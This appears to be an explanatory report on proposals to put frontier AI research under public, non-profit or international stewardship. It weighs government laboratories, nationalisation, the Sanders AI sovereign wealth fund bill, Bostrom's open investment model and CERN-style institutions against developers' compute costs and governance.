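# Public-interest and non-profit models for running frontier AI research, and the precedents of internet standards and telecommunications regulation

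## What it means to run AI research in the public interest

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the research that produces them. Companies do nearly all of this research, and most of them answer to investors. Some scholars, officials and campaigners want it to be run instead by a government, an international laboratory, regulated universities or democratically controlled non-profit organisations. They often cite as precedents institutions that already oversee a shared technology, above all the bodies that write internet standards and the agencies that regulate telephone networks.

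Compute is the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run AI models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it.

### Who does the research, and at what cost

Five American-owned developers use the most compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide; Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere between 1 and 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

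China has the other large group of developers, but its six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Universities have almost stopped producing leading models on their own. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, covers 95 "notable" models from 2025, a hand-picked set that is broader than the frontier. Companies produced 87 of them, and academia on its own produced one.

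Cost explains much of this. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's count, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports, from the company's filings, total operating expenses of $17.5 billion and revenue of $17 billion for the quarter. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is some thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's rate. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Among the cloud companies behind the developers, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 investment plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion, which covers all their capital spending, not only AI.

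Research is only part of what an AI developer spends, since running models for customers is also expensive. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and development.

All five of these organisations answer to investors, who are private in OpenAI's case and hold publicly traded shares in the other four. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to publicly traded companies. SpaceXAI belongs to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. Anthropic went public on November 19 of that year and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial share sale in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI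 is a for-profit company under a non-profit foundation.

### Five powers

To say that someone should run AI research "for the public" is to say that someone should be its steward. Stewardship here means holding certain powers over the research on behalf of people other than the holder. There are five:

- to fund the work, or to withdraw the money;
- to set the research agenda, including what to leave alone;
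- to decide on release and access: who may use a model, on what terms, and whether anyone outside gets the weights;
- to halt work that is already under way;
- to stop outsiders from doing the same work.

Different bodies can hold these powers. At Anthropic, shareholders and customers supply the money, while managers set the agenda and decide on releases. The board ultimately holds the power to halt, and shareholders do not control the board. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose trustees have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the founders casts 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Nobody at Anthropic holds the fifth power, but governments hold part of it. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales to China of certain AI chips and of the machines that make them.

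Discussions about who should own a laboratory tend to overlook this important fifth power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's prospectus as a statement that it will not slow frontier development on its own, because a slowdown does no good unless the whole industry joins. Even if this position is self-serving, any developer that can halt only itself faces the same problem, whoever owns it. Transferring one laboratory to a public body therefore gives that body at most the first four powers, and only over one of several competitors.

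### Three jobs

Proposals for reform often conflate doing AI research, coordinating the developers who do it, and regulating them. Doing the research means employing scientists, buying compute and training models. Coordinating means getting independent developers to voluntarily share knowledge or follow common practices. A regulator makes rules for developers and can punish those who break them.

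*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest early survey of this subject. Its eleven authors, several of them at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, sorted eight possible functions of international institutions into two groups. The first concerns science and its diffusion: conducting safety research, building expert consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The second concerns rules: setting safety standards, helping countries to implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as compute. These groups don't match the three-way division. Building consensus is coordination, although the paper groups it with science. Setting standards is coordination as long as compliance is voluntary, and becomes regulation once somebody can enforce it.

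Ho and colleagues divided the eight functions among four possible organisations, each with its own weakness. A commission modelled on the UN's climate panel would assess the evidence, but it would have little settled science to work from and would attract political pressure. A governance organisation would set standards and perhaps check compliance, but international standard-setting is slow. To provide access, a "collaborative" would develop or buy frontier systems and share them among its members, but this could spread technology that can also be used as a weapon. A joint safety project would need access to models that belong to companies, and might draw safety researchers away from the companies developing them.

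There can be good reasons for one organisation to do more than one of these jobs. The same paper suggests that countries could get access to the collaborative's models in return for accepting rules, so the collaborative's research would give a regulator something to bargain with. But it is a mistake to treat success at one job as evidence about another, and three institutions show how different the jobs are. Los Alamos, an American national laboratory, does research for the government that owns it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, whose volunteers write many of the internet's technical standards, coordinates companies, which adopt the standards voluntarily because they want their equipment to work together. The Federal Communications Commission regulates American telecommunications through licences and fines.

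| Power | National laboratory | Internet standards body | Telecom regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund research | The state pays | No | Rarely |
| Set the agenda | Yes, with its sponsoring department | Only for its own standards | No |
| Decide on release and access | Yes, for its own results | No | Can set conditions on services |
| Halt work | Yes, its own | No | Can stop a service, seldom research |
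| Stop outsiders | No | No | Yes, where the law demands a licence |

The standards body has almost none of the five powers, which limits its use as a model for controlling a dangerous technology. The regulator can stop outsiders from transmitting, but it oversees services on the market and has little to do with the laboratory research that precedes them.

### Public, non-profit, open, democratic

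Much of the persuasion in this debate relies on four adjectives with quite separate meanings. An organisation is public if the state owns it. It is non-profit if it may not pay any surplus it earns to the people who control it, a rule economists call the non-distribution constraint. It is open if outsiders can inspect and use what it makes. It is democratic if its members, or the people its decisions affect, can choose and remove its decision-makers.

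Each property can occur without the other three. The Saudi state owns almost all of the oil company Saudi Aramco, which pays dividends, guards its technology and answers to a monarchy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a private charity in California, decided in 2018 not to publish most of its new research, and no electorate chooses its board. DeepSeek, a Chinese company controlled by its founder, publishes the weights of its models for anyone to download. Mondragon, a federation of Spanish worker co-operatives, is a private business that gives its worker-members one vote each and shares its profits among them.

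The phrase "public AI" can easily blur these meanings. *Policy 101*, a primer by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir from Harvard's Ash Center, describes it as development through government entities and non-profit organisations, then adopts a definition that also includes utility-style regulation of private companies. Together these cover two kinds of owner and two of the three jobs. It is reasonable to want all of them, but a government data centre and price rules on OpenAI need separate arguments.

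### The argument for a different steward

Most proposals rest on some version of the following four premises:

1. The results of frontier research affect everyone.
2. Investor-owned developers have incentives that diverge from the public's.
3. Regulation from outside cannot fully correct this.
4. Some other steward would do better, and could keep up.

Few people dispute that the results of AI research affect everyone. Ho and colleagues note that accidents and misuse cross borders, so a country can be harmed by AI systems that its own laws don't cover. On its own, this gives very little reason to prefer public or non-profit research, since the same is true of aircraft and medicines, which private companies make.

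The case that a developer's incentives diverge from the public's starts with the fact that the developer collects the revenue from a release but bears only part of the harm if the release goes wrong. While it waits, it loses customers to rivals. Even Anthropic, whose founders took great trouble to shield it from shareholders, has to find the money for $895 billion of commitments. Mowshowitz also interprets its prospectus to mean that the business will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, which is among the developments that worry safety researchers most. Developers' secrecy also supports the case. They withheld the training code of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and Stanford HAI observes that this makes it hard for outsiders to reproduce results or check safety claims.

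Investors, however, do not only push for speed. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's shares fell by roughly 7% in October 2026 when it missed forecasts and heavy AI investment pushed its free cash flow below zero. A more serious objection is that the haste comes from rivalry and would continue under a different owner. States also compete, and Ho and colleagues expect the geopolitical rewards of AI to make governments reluctant to regulate it. A government laboratory racing a foreign one would also have reasons to cut testing short.

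This objection seems right about haste but much weaker about everything else. Rivalry between states does not explain why a company neglects languages with few paying users or sets prices that poor countries cannot afford. Ownership probably does affect those choices.

Support for the claim that regulation cannot fully correct the problem comes from OpenAI itself. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) states that the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab" and that policymakers have little visibility into how far AI is already speeding up its own development. It proposes a modest remedy, in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes. The center could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead without penalty. OpenAI has an obvious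 interest in that design. Under any design, a regulator can forbid a product but can hardly make a company pursue unprofitable research, so regulation has less influence over the research agenda than over the other four powers.

Defenders of regulation reply that most of these are faults of today's regulators, not of regulation itself. Congress could give the Center a veto and the staff to use it. The industry is also unusually easy to oversee, because it has only a handful of leading developers and a single Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Frontier training takes so much compute that inspectors have a fair chance of noticing it. The strongest argument is that a state that cannot recruit enough experts to inspect a laboratory is unlikely to find enough to run one, which counts against public ownership as much as it defends regulation.

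The word "fully" makes the premise too easy to grant, since regulation does not fully correct anything. The argument holds only if the harm left over after good regulation exceeds the harm a new steward would cause, and this depends entirely on who the steward is.

Keeping up depends partly on money. A laboratory without customers would avoid the cost of serving them but lack the revenue that pays for the companies' research. It could save far more by following instead of leading. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training of the models it released. Most of the rest went on finding out what to train, and a follower can learn much of that from the leader's results. But a follower has no say over what the leader builds or when it stops. To have that say, a steward must either match the companies' spending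 or hold the fifth power, which would remove the need to keep up.

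## Research run by a government, and public ownership of AI companies

A government could in principle match the AI companies' spending, and only a government can forbid others to do the same research. Proposals to put a government in charge differ in what the state would own, whom it would employ and whether private developers would continue their own work.

### Five arrangements

In an agency's own laboratory, such as the US Naval Research Laboratory, the state owns the equipment and employs the researchers as civil servants. Officials can redirect the work by giving orders, but government pay scales and hiring rules apply to almost all staff.

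In a contractor-run laboratory, the state owns the site, pays for the research and approves the plan of work, while an outside organisation employs the staff under a contract that comes up for renewal. The US Department of Energy uses this form for 16 of its 17 national laboratories. UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and a research non-profit, runs Oak Ridge, and the University of California has long helped to manage the weapons laboratories. Because the staff are not civil servants, the contractor can pay them more than an agency could.

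A public option is a publicly provided service that competes with private ones without replacing them. The term refers to a role in the market, so an agency or a contractor could run one.

Nationalisation is the transfer of a private company, or control of it, to the state. It can be temporary, like the US government's takeover of the telephone system in 1918.

In a public equity stake, the state owns some of a company's shares and private investors own the rest. The People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank, points out that Norway has two portfolios of such stakes. Its wealth fund holds diversified investments for financial return, and its portfolio of state enterprises contains large stakes in companies it considers strategic, including 67% of the energy company Equinor. A government can also hold a "golden share", which lets it veto certain decisions regardless of the share's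 financial value. President Trump used one to stop U.S. Steel from closing a plant in Illinois.

| Arrangement | Fund research | Set the agenda | Decide on release and access | Halt work | Stop outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's own laboratory | Yes | Yes, by order | Yes | Its own | No |
| Contractor-run laboratory | Yes | Yes, through the contract | Yes, within the contract | Its own | No |
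| Public option | Yes | For the public model | For the public model | Its own | No |
| Nationalised company | Yes | Yes | Yes | That company's | No |
| Equity stake | Only by buying new shares | In proportion to its votes | In proportion to its votes | If it has enough votes | No |

The last column is the same in every row because the power to stop outsiders comes from legislation, whatever the state owns. American nuclear policy after the Second World War combined state ownership with legislation. Contractor-run laboratories designed the weapons, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government sole ownership of fissile material, so nobody else in the country could legally build nuclear weapons. Nationalising every American AI developer would come close to the same result within the United States, but it would not restrict Chinese developers.

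### The case for a public option

The Public AI Network, a coalition that campaigns for public investment in AI, compares the technology to railways, electricity and broadcasting in its white paper *Public AI* (2024). It calls for AI systems that everyone can use free or at cost, whose development the public ultimately controls, and whose funding keeps them permanently available and out of private hands. The network objects to relying on regulation because rules can slow AI development but not direct it. It argues that a public provider could work on problems that companies neglect, and that private companies would find it harder to exploit customers who always had a cheap, good alternative.

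In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, published the same year, Sitaraman and Pascal start from the state's own needs. They want the US government to build data centres, run models on them, organise public data for training and hire its own experts. Their main worry is dependence on a single AI supplier, which could raise its prices or withdraw its service over a political disagreement. They compare this to Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network, which gave him influence over the war in Ukraine. Even a public system used only by officials would help, because the government could threaten to do the work itself. Its experts would also be better judges of what contractors offered.

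In *Build AI by the People, for the People* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed a federal programme to develop models that anyone could reuse. They saw no need for the state to own chip factories or data centres. They rejected the cheaper option of licensing models from companies because it would give the public no control over how the models were trained. They accepted that a public model might be worse or arrive later, but thought wider access justified this.

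The journalist Ezra Klein brought the idea to a larger audience in a *New York Times* essay of May 31, 2026. According to the summary in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), Klein argued that public debate had focused on preventing harm and neglected what the public might want from AI. His agenda included a publicly controlled frontier model, cheap compute for universities and public agencies, new public datasets, and government promises to buy AI solutions to public problems. He pointed out that AI's success at predicting protein shapes depended on the Protein Data Bank, which public money has supported since the 1970s.

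These proposals would give one institution several purposes, some much easier to achieve than others. A competent model that lags behind the best would be enough for neglected languages, benefit claims and much of science. Independence from suppliers requires a better model, because an army that needs the best system available cannot credibly threaten to switch to a worse one.

The argument about prices has also weakened. Schneier and Sanders themselves observed in August 2026 that open-source and Chinese developers, only a few months behind the leaders, give similar models away. Private companies therefore already compete with free models, and a public model would add little pressure on prices. A public model could still offer training data and methods that outsiders can inspect, and a guarantee that no owner will withdraw it. The Swiss model Apertus, which public researchers trained on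 appropriately licensed data, is one example. Sanders and Schneier (2026) praise its transparency and legal compliance in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, but concede that it does not seriously compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on performance.

### What governments have built

In 2023 Schneier and Sanders estimated that the computing needed to train a competitive model cost more than $100 million, which many government agencies could have afforded. Anthropic now spends about that much on compute and related infrastructure each day. Public programmes have also grown, but from a much lower base.

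The National AI Research Resource is meant to give American academics access to compute, data and training. A congressional task force recommended in January 2023 that the government invest $2.6 billion in it, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute in four weeks. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in 2024. Sitaraman and Pascal criticised the pilot that year for supporting few projects and relying on the dominant AI companies to contribute computing time.

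The Department of Energy has much more hardware. The White House requested $455 million for the department's AI programme in its 2025 budget. In November 2025 President Trump ordered a broader effort, the Genesis Mission, to connect the department's supercomputers, data and laboratories into one platform for science. Its plans include Solstice, a machine at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each chip is as powerful as two or more H100s, so Solstice would have roughly an eighth of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The department is building Solstice with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle, so the project also has the dependence on private companies that Sitaraman and Pascal complained about.

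California is at the planning stage. SB 53, a state law of September 2025, created a consortium to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute and report by January 1, 2027. The law does not fund chip purchases, and even the planning is conditional on money from the legislature. In Switzerland, researchers trained Apertus on the Alps supercomputer, which has about 10,000 chips comparable to the H100, less than 1% of OpenAI's total.

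These programmes help scientists who would otherwise have almost no compute. They leave every decision about frontier models with the companies.

### Nationalising the leading developers

A government would reach the frontier much faster by buying or seizing an existing developer than by building its own. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposed that the government take over the two companies if investors gave up on them, when doing so would be cheapest. They doubted that either company would ever make a lasting profit, because each new model is expensive and loses its value within months. The government would separate the companies' research from their data centres. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and the data centres would become local or regional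 utilities with strict rules on what they could charge. Executives and investors would receive no payout, and researchers' pay would fall to civil-service levels.

Investors still have confidence in Anthropic, whose share sale three months later was the largest in history. As long as they do, the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners a fair price if it took over the company. The government would also take on the running costs. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operating expenses would come to $70 billion a year, more than a third of the roughly $200 billion that Congress spends on all research and development, by Schneier and Sanders's figure. Revenue from customers currently covers nearly all of these expenses. A government agency could cover them the same way if it kept selling to those customers, but it would then need to please them much as the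 company does now. If it gave its models away, taxpayers would have to cover the expenses.

Keeping staff is another problem, because a government can acquire chips and weights but researchers can resign. Schneier and Sanders say that anyone unhappy with civil-service pay can go elsewhere, which is reasonable if the private industry has collapsed. If only one or two companies had failed, the remaining companies would hire the best people, and the state's laboratory would decline.

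### The Sanders bill

A public stake leaves the company, its staff and its private investors in place. The most detailed proposal for one is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it lapses when that Congress ends in January 2027. In a June survey, though, about seven in ten Americans agreed that AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to a public fund (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel Laureates just warned AI could displace workers*).

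The bill would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models (those that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train). Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI business within 90 days. The separated business could not lend to, invest in, share directors with or enter joint ventures with non-AI firms. Google would have to spin off Gemini, but the new company could keep AI data centres because these also count as AI business.

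Each AI company would then pay a one-time tax in shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The bill requires new shares rather than existing ones, so the company must create another 100 and give them to the Treasury, which then holds half of the 200 shares. An investor who owned 10% of the company now owns 5%, and the company receives no money.

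The state's half would not shrink afterwards, because whenever the company issued more shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the government an equal number. This provision could matter more than the initial tax. A company that sold ten new shares to raise money would have to give the government another ten, so its existing owners would give up about twice as much of the company for the same cash. Developers that need hundreds of billions of dollars would have a strong reason to borrow instead, or to build less.

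A commission of seven would manage the shares. The president would appoint its members, with the Senate's consent, from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. Four seats would be for specialists in AI, privacy, labour and the management of public funds, and one would be for a specialist in public safety or national security. The chair and vice-chair would need no particular speciality. No more than four members could belong to one party. Members would serve for five years, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may not hold, since the Supreme Court struck down the same protection for the head of a consumer-finance agency in 2020.

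The commission would vote the shares and elect as many directors to each board as the shares allow. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for doing so. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but would need one more vote to pass one. Some shareholders never vote, so in practice it would usually win. The tax would apply to each class of share separately, so founders could not keep control through special shares with extra votes.

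This would give the state real influence over a company's agenda and releases, and probably the ability to halt its work. It might not let the state slow the whole domestic industry, which Sanders says the public must be able to do. The bill covers every large American developer, but another clause forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct, and an agreement to delay the next generation of models would look very much like coordination. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban, because the commission's directors all have identical goals. If courts did enforce it, the commission could halt one company for reasons particular to that company but could hardly halt them all together, so a slowdown would again need ordinary legislation.

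Opponents also question whether the tax is legal. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites the law professor Ilya Somin's argument that the tax would violate the constitutional ban on taking property without compensation. The sponsors call it a tax, and Congress has wide powers to tax, but no court has ruled on a tax that transfers half of a company's ownership.

Sanders justifies his proposal by saying that the companies trained their models on humanity's collective work. Cato's scholars reply that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*). The reply has some merit, because books and photographs belong to the people who made them, many of whom are not American. The argument from training data therefore supports paying authors at least as well as it supports paying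 every US resident.

### The promised payment

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay out 5% of its value each year, or more than $1,000 per person. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,023 for each of about 342 million people.

The $7 trillion is harder to account for. If it represents half of the companies, they must be worth $14 trillion. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* puts Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.7 trillion combined, and that includes Google's search engine and Meta's social networks, which the public would not get a share of. Much of the estimate must therefore come from chipmakers and cloud companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. The People's Policy Project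 counts only Anthropic, OpenAI and a Gemini split off from Google, and values the government's half at just over $1 trillion, which would yield about $150 per person.

The companies might not be able to pay this much. The bill bars any distribution that would require the fund to sell shares, so dividends are the natural source of the money. Private investors would hold the other half of the shares and receive the same dividend per share, so putting $350 billion into the fund would require the companies to pay out $700 billion, or 5% of their $14 trillion value. A company valued at more than twenty times its annual profit cannot pay out 5% of its value even if it distributes all of that profit.

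In the last full financial years before the bill, Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together made about $490 billion in profit from all their businesses, AI and otherwise. Profits have since grown, especially at Nvidia. Even so, $700 billion is close to what four of the five planned to invest in 2026, and they could not easily distribute that much and still make those investments. Anthropic spent more on its operations than it earned in the third quarter of 2026 and has nothing to distribute.

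The fund could sell shares instead. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its 50% stake in each company would fall to about 30% after ten years, and it would lose the power to block decisions. The bill also allows Congress to appropriate less than the full 5%. For now, the fund could pay $1,000 a year or keep its control over growing companies, but probably not both.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly suggested a much smaller form of public ownership, in which each leading AI company would give 5% of its shares to the government (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). The stake could pay the public something if the companies prospered, but it would give the government almost no say in how they are run.

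### Bostrom's alternative

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that private companies develop the most advanced AI, with people, institutions and governments around the world free to buy their shares. The host country would regulate and tax the companies much as it does now, under laws that protect foreign investors. Bostrom argues that this would be quicker to arrange than a new public institution because it uses existing corporate and property law. It would also give other countries a financial interest in the leading project's success, and so less reason to sabotage it or race against it.

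Bostrom's model is fairer to foreigners than Sanders's bill but offers less to the poor. A farmer in Kenya would get nothing from Sanders's fund, although Kenyan writing helped to train AI models. Under Bostrom's model the farmer could buy shares, but only with money to spare. The model also does little to change who controls the companies. Anyone with a suitable brokerage account can now buy Anthropic's shares, but its founders and its trust still control it. Wide ownership spreads the profits and the risk of loss, but under Bostrom's model the companies' managers and the host country's regulators would still decide what to build and when to stop.

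### Pay, procurement and pace

A common objection to government research is that the state is too slow and pays too little. Lockwood makes this objection in *A critique of the call for public AI*, drawing on his experience working on supercomputers for a national laboratory and then in the AI industry. He finds Sitaraman and Pascal's hope for a "more affordable mission-driven staff" absurd. He argues that a government would have to pay leading researchers more than the president, and that many would still refuse to work where decisions need consensus and managers can rarely dismiss poor performers. He also asks what would happen to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget, since idle chips lose a great deal of money.

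The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The government has no business in AI*, a reply to Klein, adds that legislators would fight over where to put the data centres and attach conditions such as union labour or American-made equipment. It predicts that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished, and cites the tax authority's outdated software and the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal health-insurance website.

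The examples are poorly chosen, because the Department of Energy has been buying some of the world's fastest supercomputers for decades. Lockwood is otherwise much more critical of public AI, but he defends this record and credits the contractors for it. His own employer, a contractor, kept paying him when a budget dispute shut down the government. His criticisms therefore apply most to agency laboratories and to Schneier and Sanders's plan for civil-service pay, and much less to contractor-run laboratories.

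Even contractor-run laboratories have not shown that they can compete at the frontier. Lockwood would like to see a government laboratory train a trillion-parameter model to completion, because the laboratories he has in mind ran only a few training steps and wrote a paper about it. A laboratory also cannot offer shares, which make up much of a leading researcher's pay at a private developer. Sitaraman and Pascal fairly reply that a state that contracts out all its expertise may lose the ability to judge the work. Contractor-run laboratories still look like the best available form for a public research programme, though the programme would probably follow the leading developers.

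An equity stake largely avoids these difficulties because the company keeps its managers and equipment. The Competitive Enterprise Institute claims that an equity stake would cause them too. This seems exaggerated, although the Sanders bill's tax on employee shares would make recruitment more expensive.

### State power over speech and surveillance

Some critics fear that control of AI would give a government too much power. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalisation, or outright ownership, and a "soft" kind that includes equity stakes and profit-sharing. He objects that officials would decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and he sees a danger to free speech as well as to innovation. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, warns in posts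 quoted in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) that a government AI could "curate reality", put Americans under mass surveillance and make benefits depend on approved behaviour.

The People's Policy Project answers that governments can coerce companies without owning shares in them. It notes that President Trump put pressure on the broadcaster CBS and shut down Anthropic's Fable model, though the state owned no part of either company. It adds that he has done little with the enterprises the state does own. The most significant use it found of his power over the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity company, was to stop the company from outsourcing some computing jobs.

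This shows that private ownership is weak protection, but public ownership may still be harmful, and an electricity company is a poor comparison for a system that answers people's questions about politics. The same think tank also recommends state ownership because it allows faster and finer control than regulation, without years of waiting for a statute or a formal rule. Those delays are partly safeguards, because rule-making gives the public notice and gives courts something to review, whereas a director can raise a concern in private. The Sanders bill would require the commission to publish its votes every quarter, but the commission's public reports on what its directors do would leave out confidential company information.

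A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests how government ownership could weaken limits on the use of AI. Anthropic supplied its Claude models for classified work on condition that the military did not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly pushed back, and the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes this as the sort of conflict that makes nationalisation plausible. If the government nationalised a lab for that reason, the new owner would be the customer that wanted the restrictions removed. A public option carries less of this risk, because people who distrust the government's model can use another one.

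### A regulator that owns shares

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in The Wire China that a government with a stake in an AI developer may hesitate to act against it on safety, competition or content. She adds that the developer might become too big to fail. The Sanders bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company. It does not stop Congress from using other money, and Congress would be strongly tempted to do so with trillions of dollars of public wealth at risk.

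Sanders and Schneier see evidence for this worry in Norway, where they believe dependence on oil companies has held the government back from climate action. They would pursue the two aims of the Sanders bill separately. Taxes, for instance on data centres' energy use, would collect the public's share of the money, and a public option would influence how the technology develops.

The People's Policy Project argues that critics of state ownership contradict themselves, since some predict that officials will chase profits and others that they will stifle companies with rules. It says the result depends on what the officials want, as postal services lose money for the public good while Equinor makes large profits. That is right, but both predictions can come true under different governments, or even under the same one. For example, a government could interfere in hiring and still resist a safety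 rule that would lower the share price.

The Sanders bill makes this second danger worse than necessary. It sets the annual distribution as a percentage of the fund's market value, so a rule that halved AI share prices would also halve the fund's maximum payout, and every household would have a reason to oppose the rule. Taxes create a weaker conflict. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits, so it benefits when companies do well, but its revenue is less closely tied to share prices and nobody receives a personal cheque that depends on them.

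Supporters of public stakes have proposed two fixes. Tech Policy Press published a call for institutional firewalls between the state's roles as shareholder and regulator, and for a rule that a public stake brings no immunity. In GeekWire, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni suggested that the stake should expire after ten or fifteen years. Etzioni admits that neither would reassure foreign customers, who would be buying from a company partly owned by the American government. A firewall could keep the commission away from safety inspectors, but Congress would still both write the safety laws and spend the fund's income.

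China's government is less troubled by the conflict because it wants to direct its companies anyway. Zhang describes a national AI investment fund with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) in initial capital that was reportedly completing talks in 2026 to invest in DeepSeek. She expects the stake to help align DeepSeek's products with the country's strategic aims, above all by making its models run well on Chinese chips. If she is right, a minority stake can influence a developer's research agenda when the state also controls much else that the developer needs. China would be investing to strengthen its national industry, and a government that buys shares for that reason has little motive to slow the research down.

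## International laboratories: the CERN and Intelsat models

A government that owns an AI laboratory still competes with foreign rivals. If several governments owned one together, they could stop racing each other, share the cost and keep any one member from using the technology alone. Proposals for such a laboratory are usually modelled on either CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, or Intelsat, the consortium through which the United States and its allies built a global system of communications satellites in the 1960s.

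### How CERN works

Twelve European states founded CERN by treaty. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which took effect in 1954, commits CERN to fundamental research, bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available.

Each CERN member state pays in proportion to its national income, on a scale that the members revise every three years, but each has one vote on the governing Council. A member can opt out of some research programmes, in which case it doesn't pay for them or vote on them. Most decisions need a simple majority. Budgets, major new programmes and the choice of a director-general need two-thirds, and admitting a new member needs the consent of every existing member.

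CERN's treaty allows each state two delegates on the Council. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, one represents the government and the other the country's scientists, and in practice the Council seeks near-unanimity. A separate committee judges the scientific merit of proposed work, and its members are chosen for their scientific standing, regardless of nationality. The staff may not take instructions from any government.

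Rich countries can accept equal votes at CERN because the treaty gives members little to compete over. CERN publishes its results, so a member that loses a vote may miss out on an experiment it wanted but still has access to everything CERN discovers. Control of a frontier AI model would be worth far more than a choice of experiments, which makes almost every part of this design harder to sustain.

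CERN also lacks some of a steward's powers. Its Council can fund work, set the agenda and halt a programme, but it has little say over what is released because CERN has a duty to publish. CERN has no authority over other laboratories, and under its treaty it is even supposed to avoid duplicating the work of its members' own laboratories.

### A European blueprint

"CERN for AI" can mean shared computers for academics, an institute for safety research, a public laboratory that builds its own models, or a merger of all the leading developers. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, is the fullest European plan. It proposes a public laboratory that would study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy and then train large models with the methods it found.

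Research would run on two tracks. On the first, programme directors would fund universities and companies across Europe, much as the US defence research agency DARPA does. A director would spend three months developing a plan and defending it to experts, then have wide freedom for five to seven years. On the second, in-house teams would do work that is too sensitive to distribute, such as cybersecurity research that could also help attackers, and work that needs one group to stay together, such as training the largest models. The split would also help politically, since countries that don't host the central laboratory would still receive research money.

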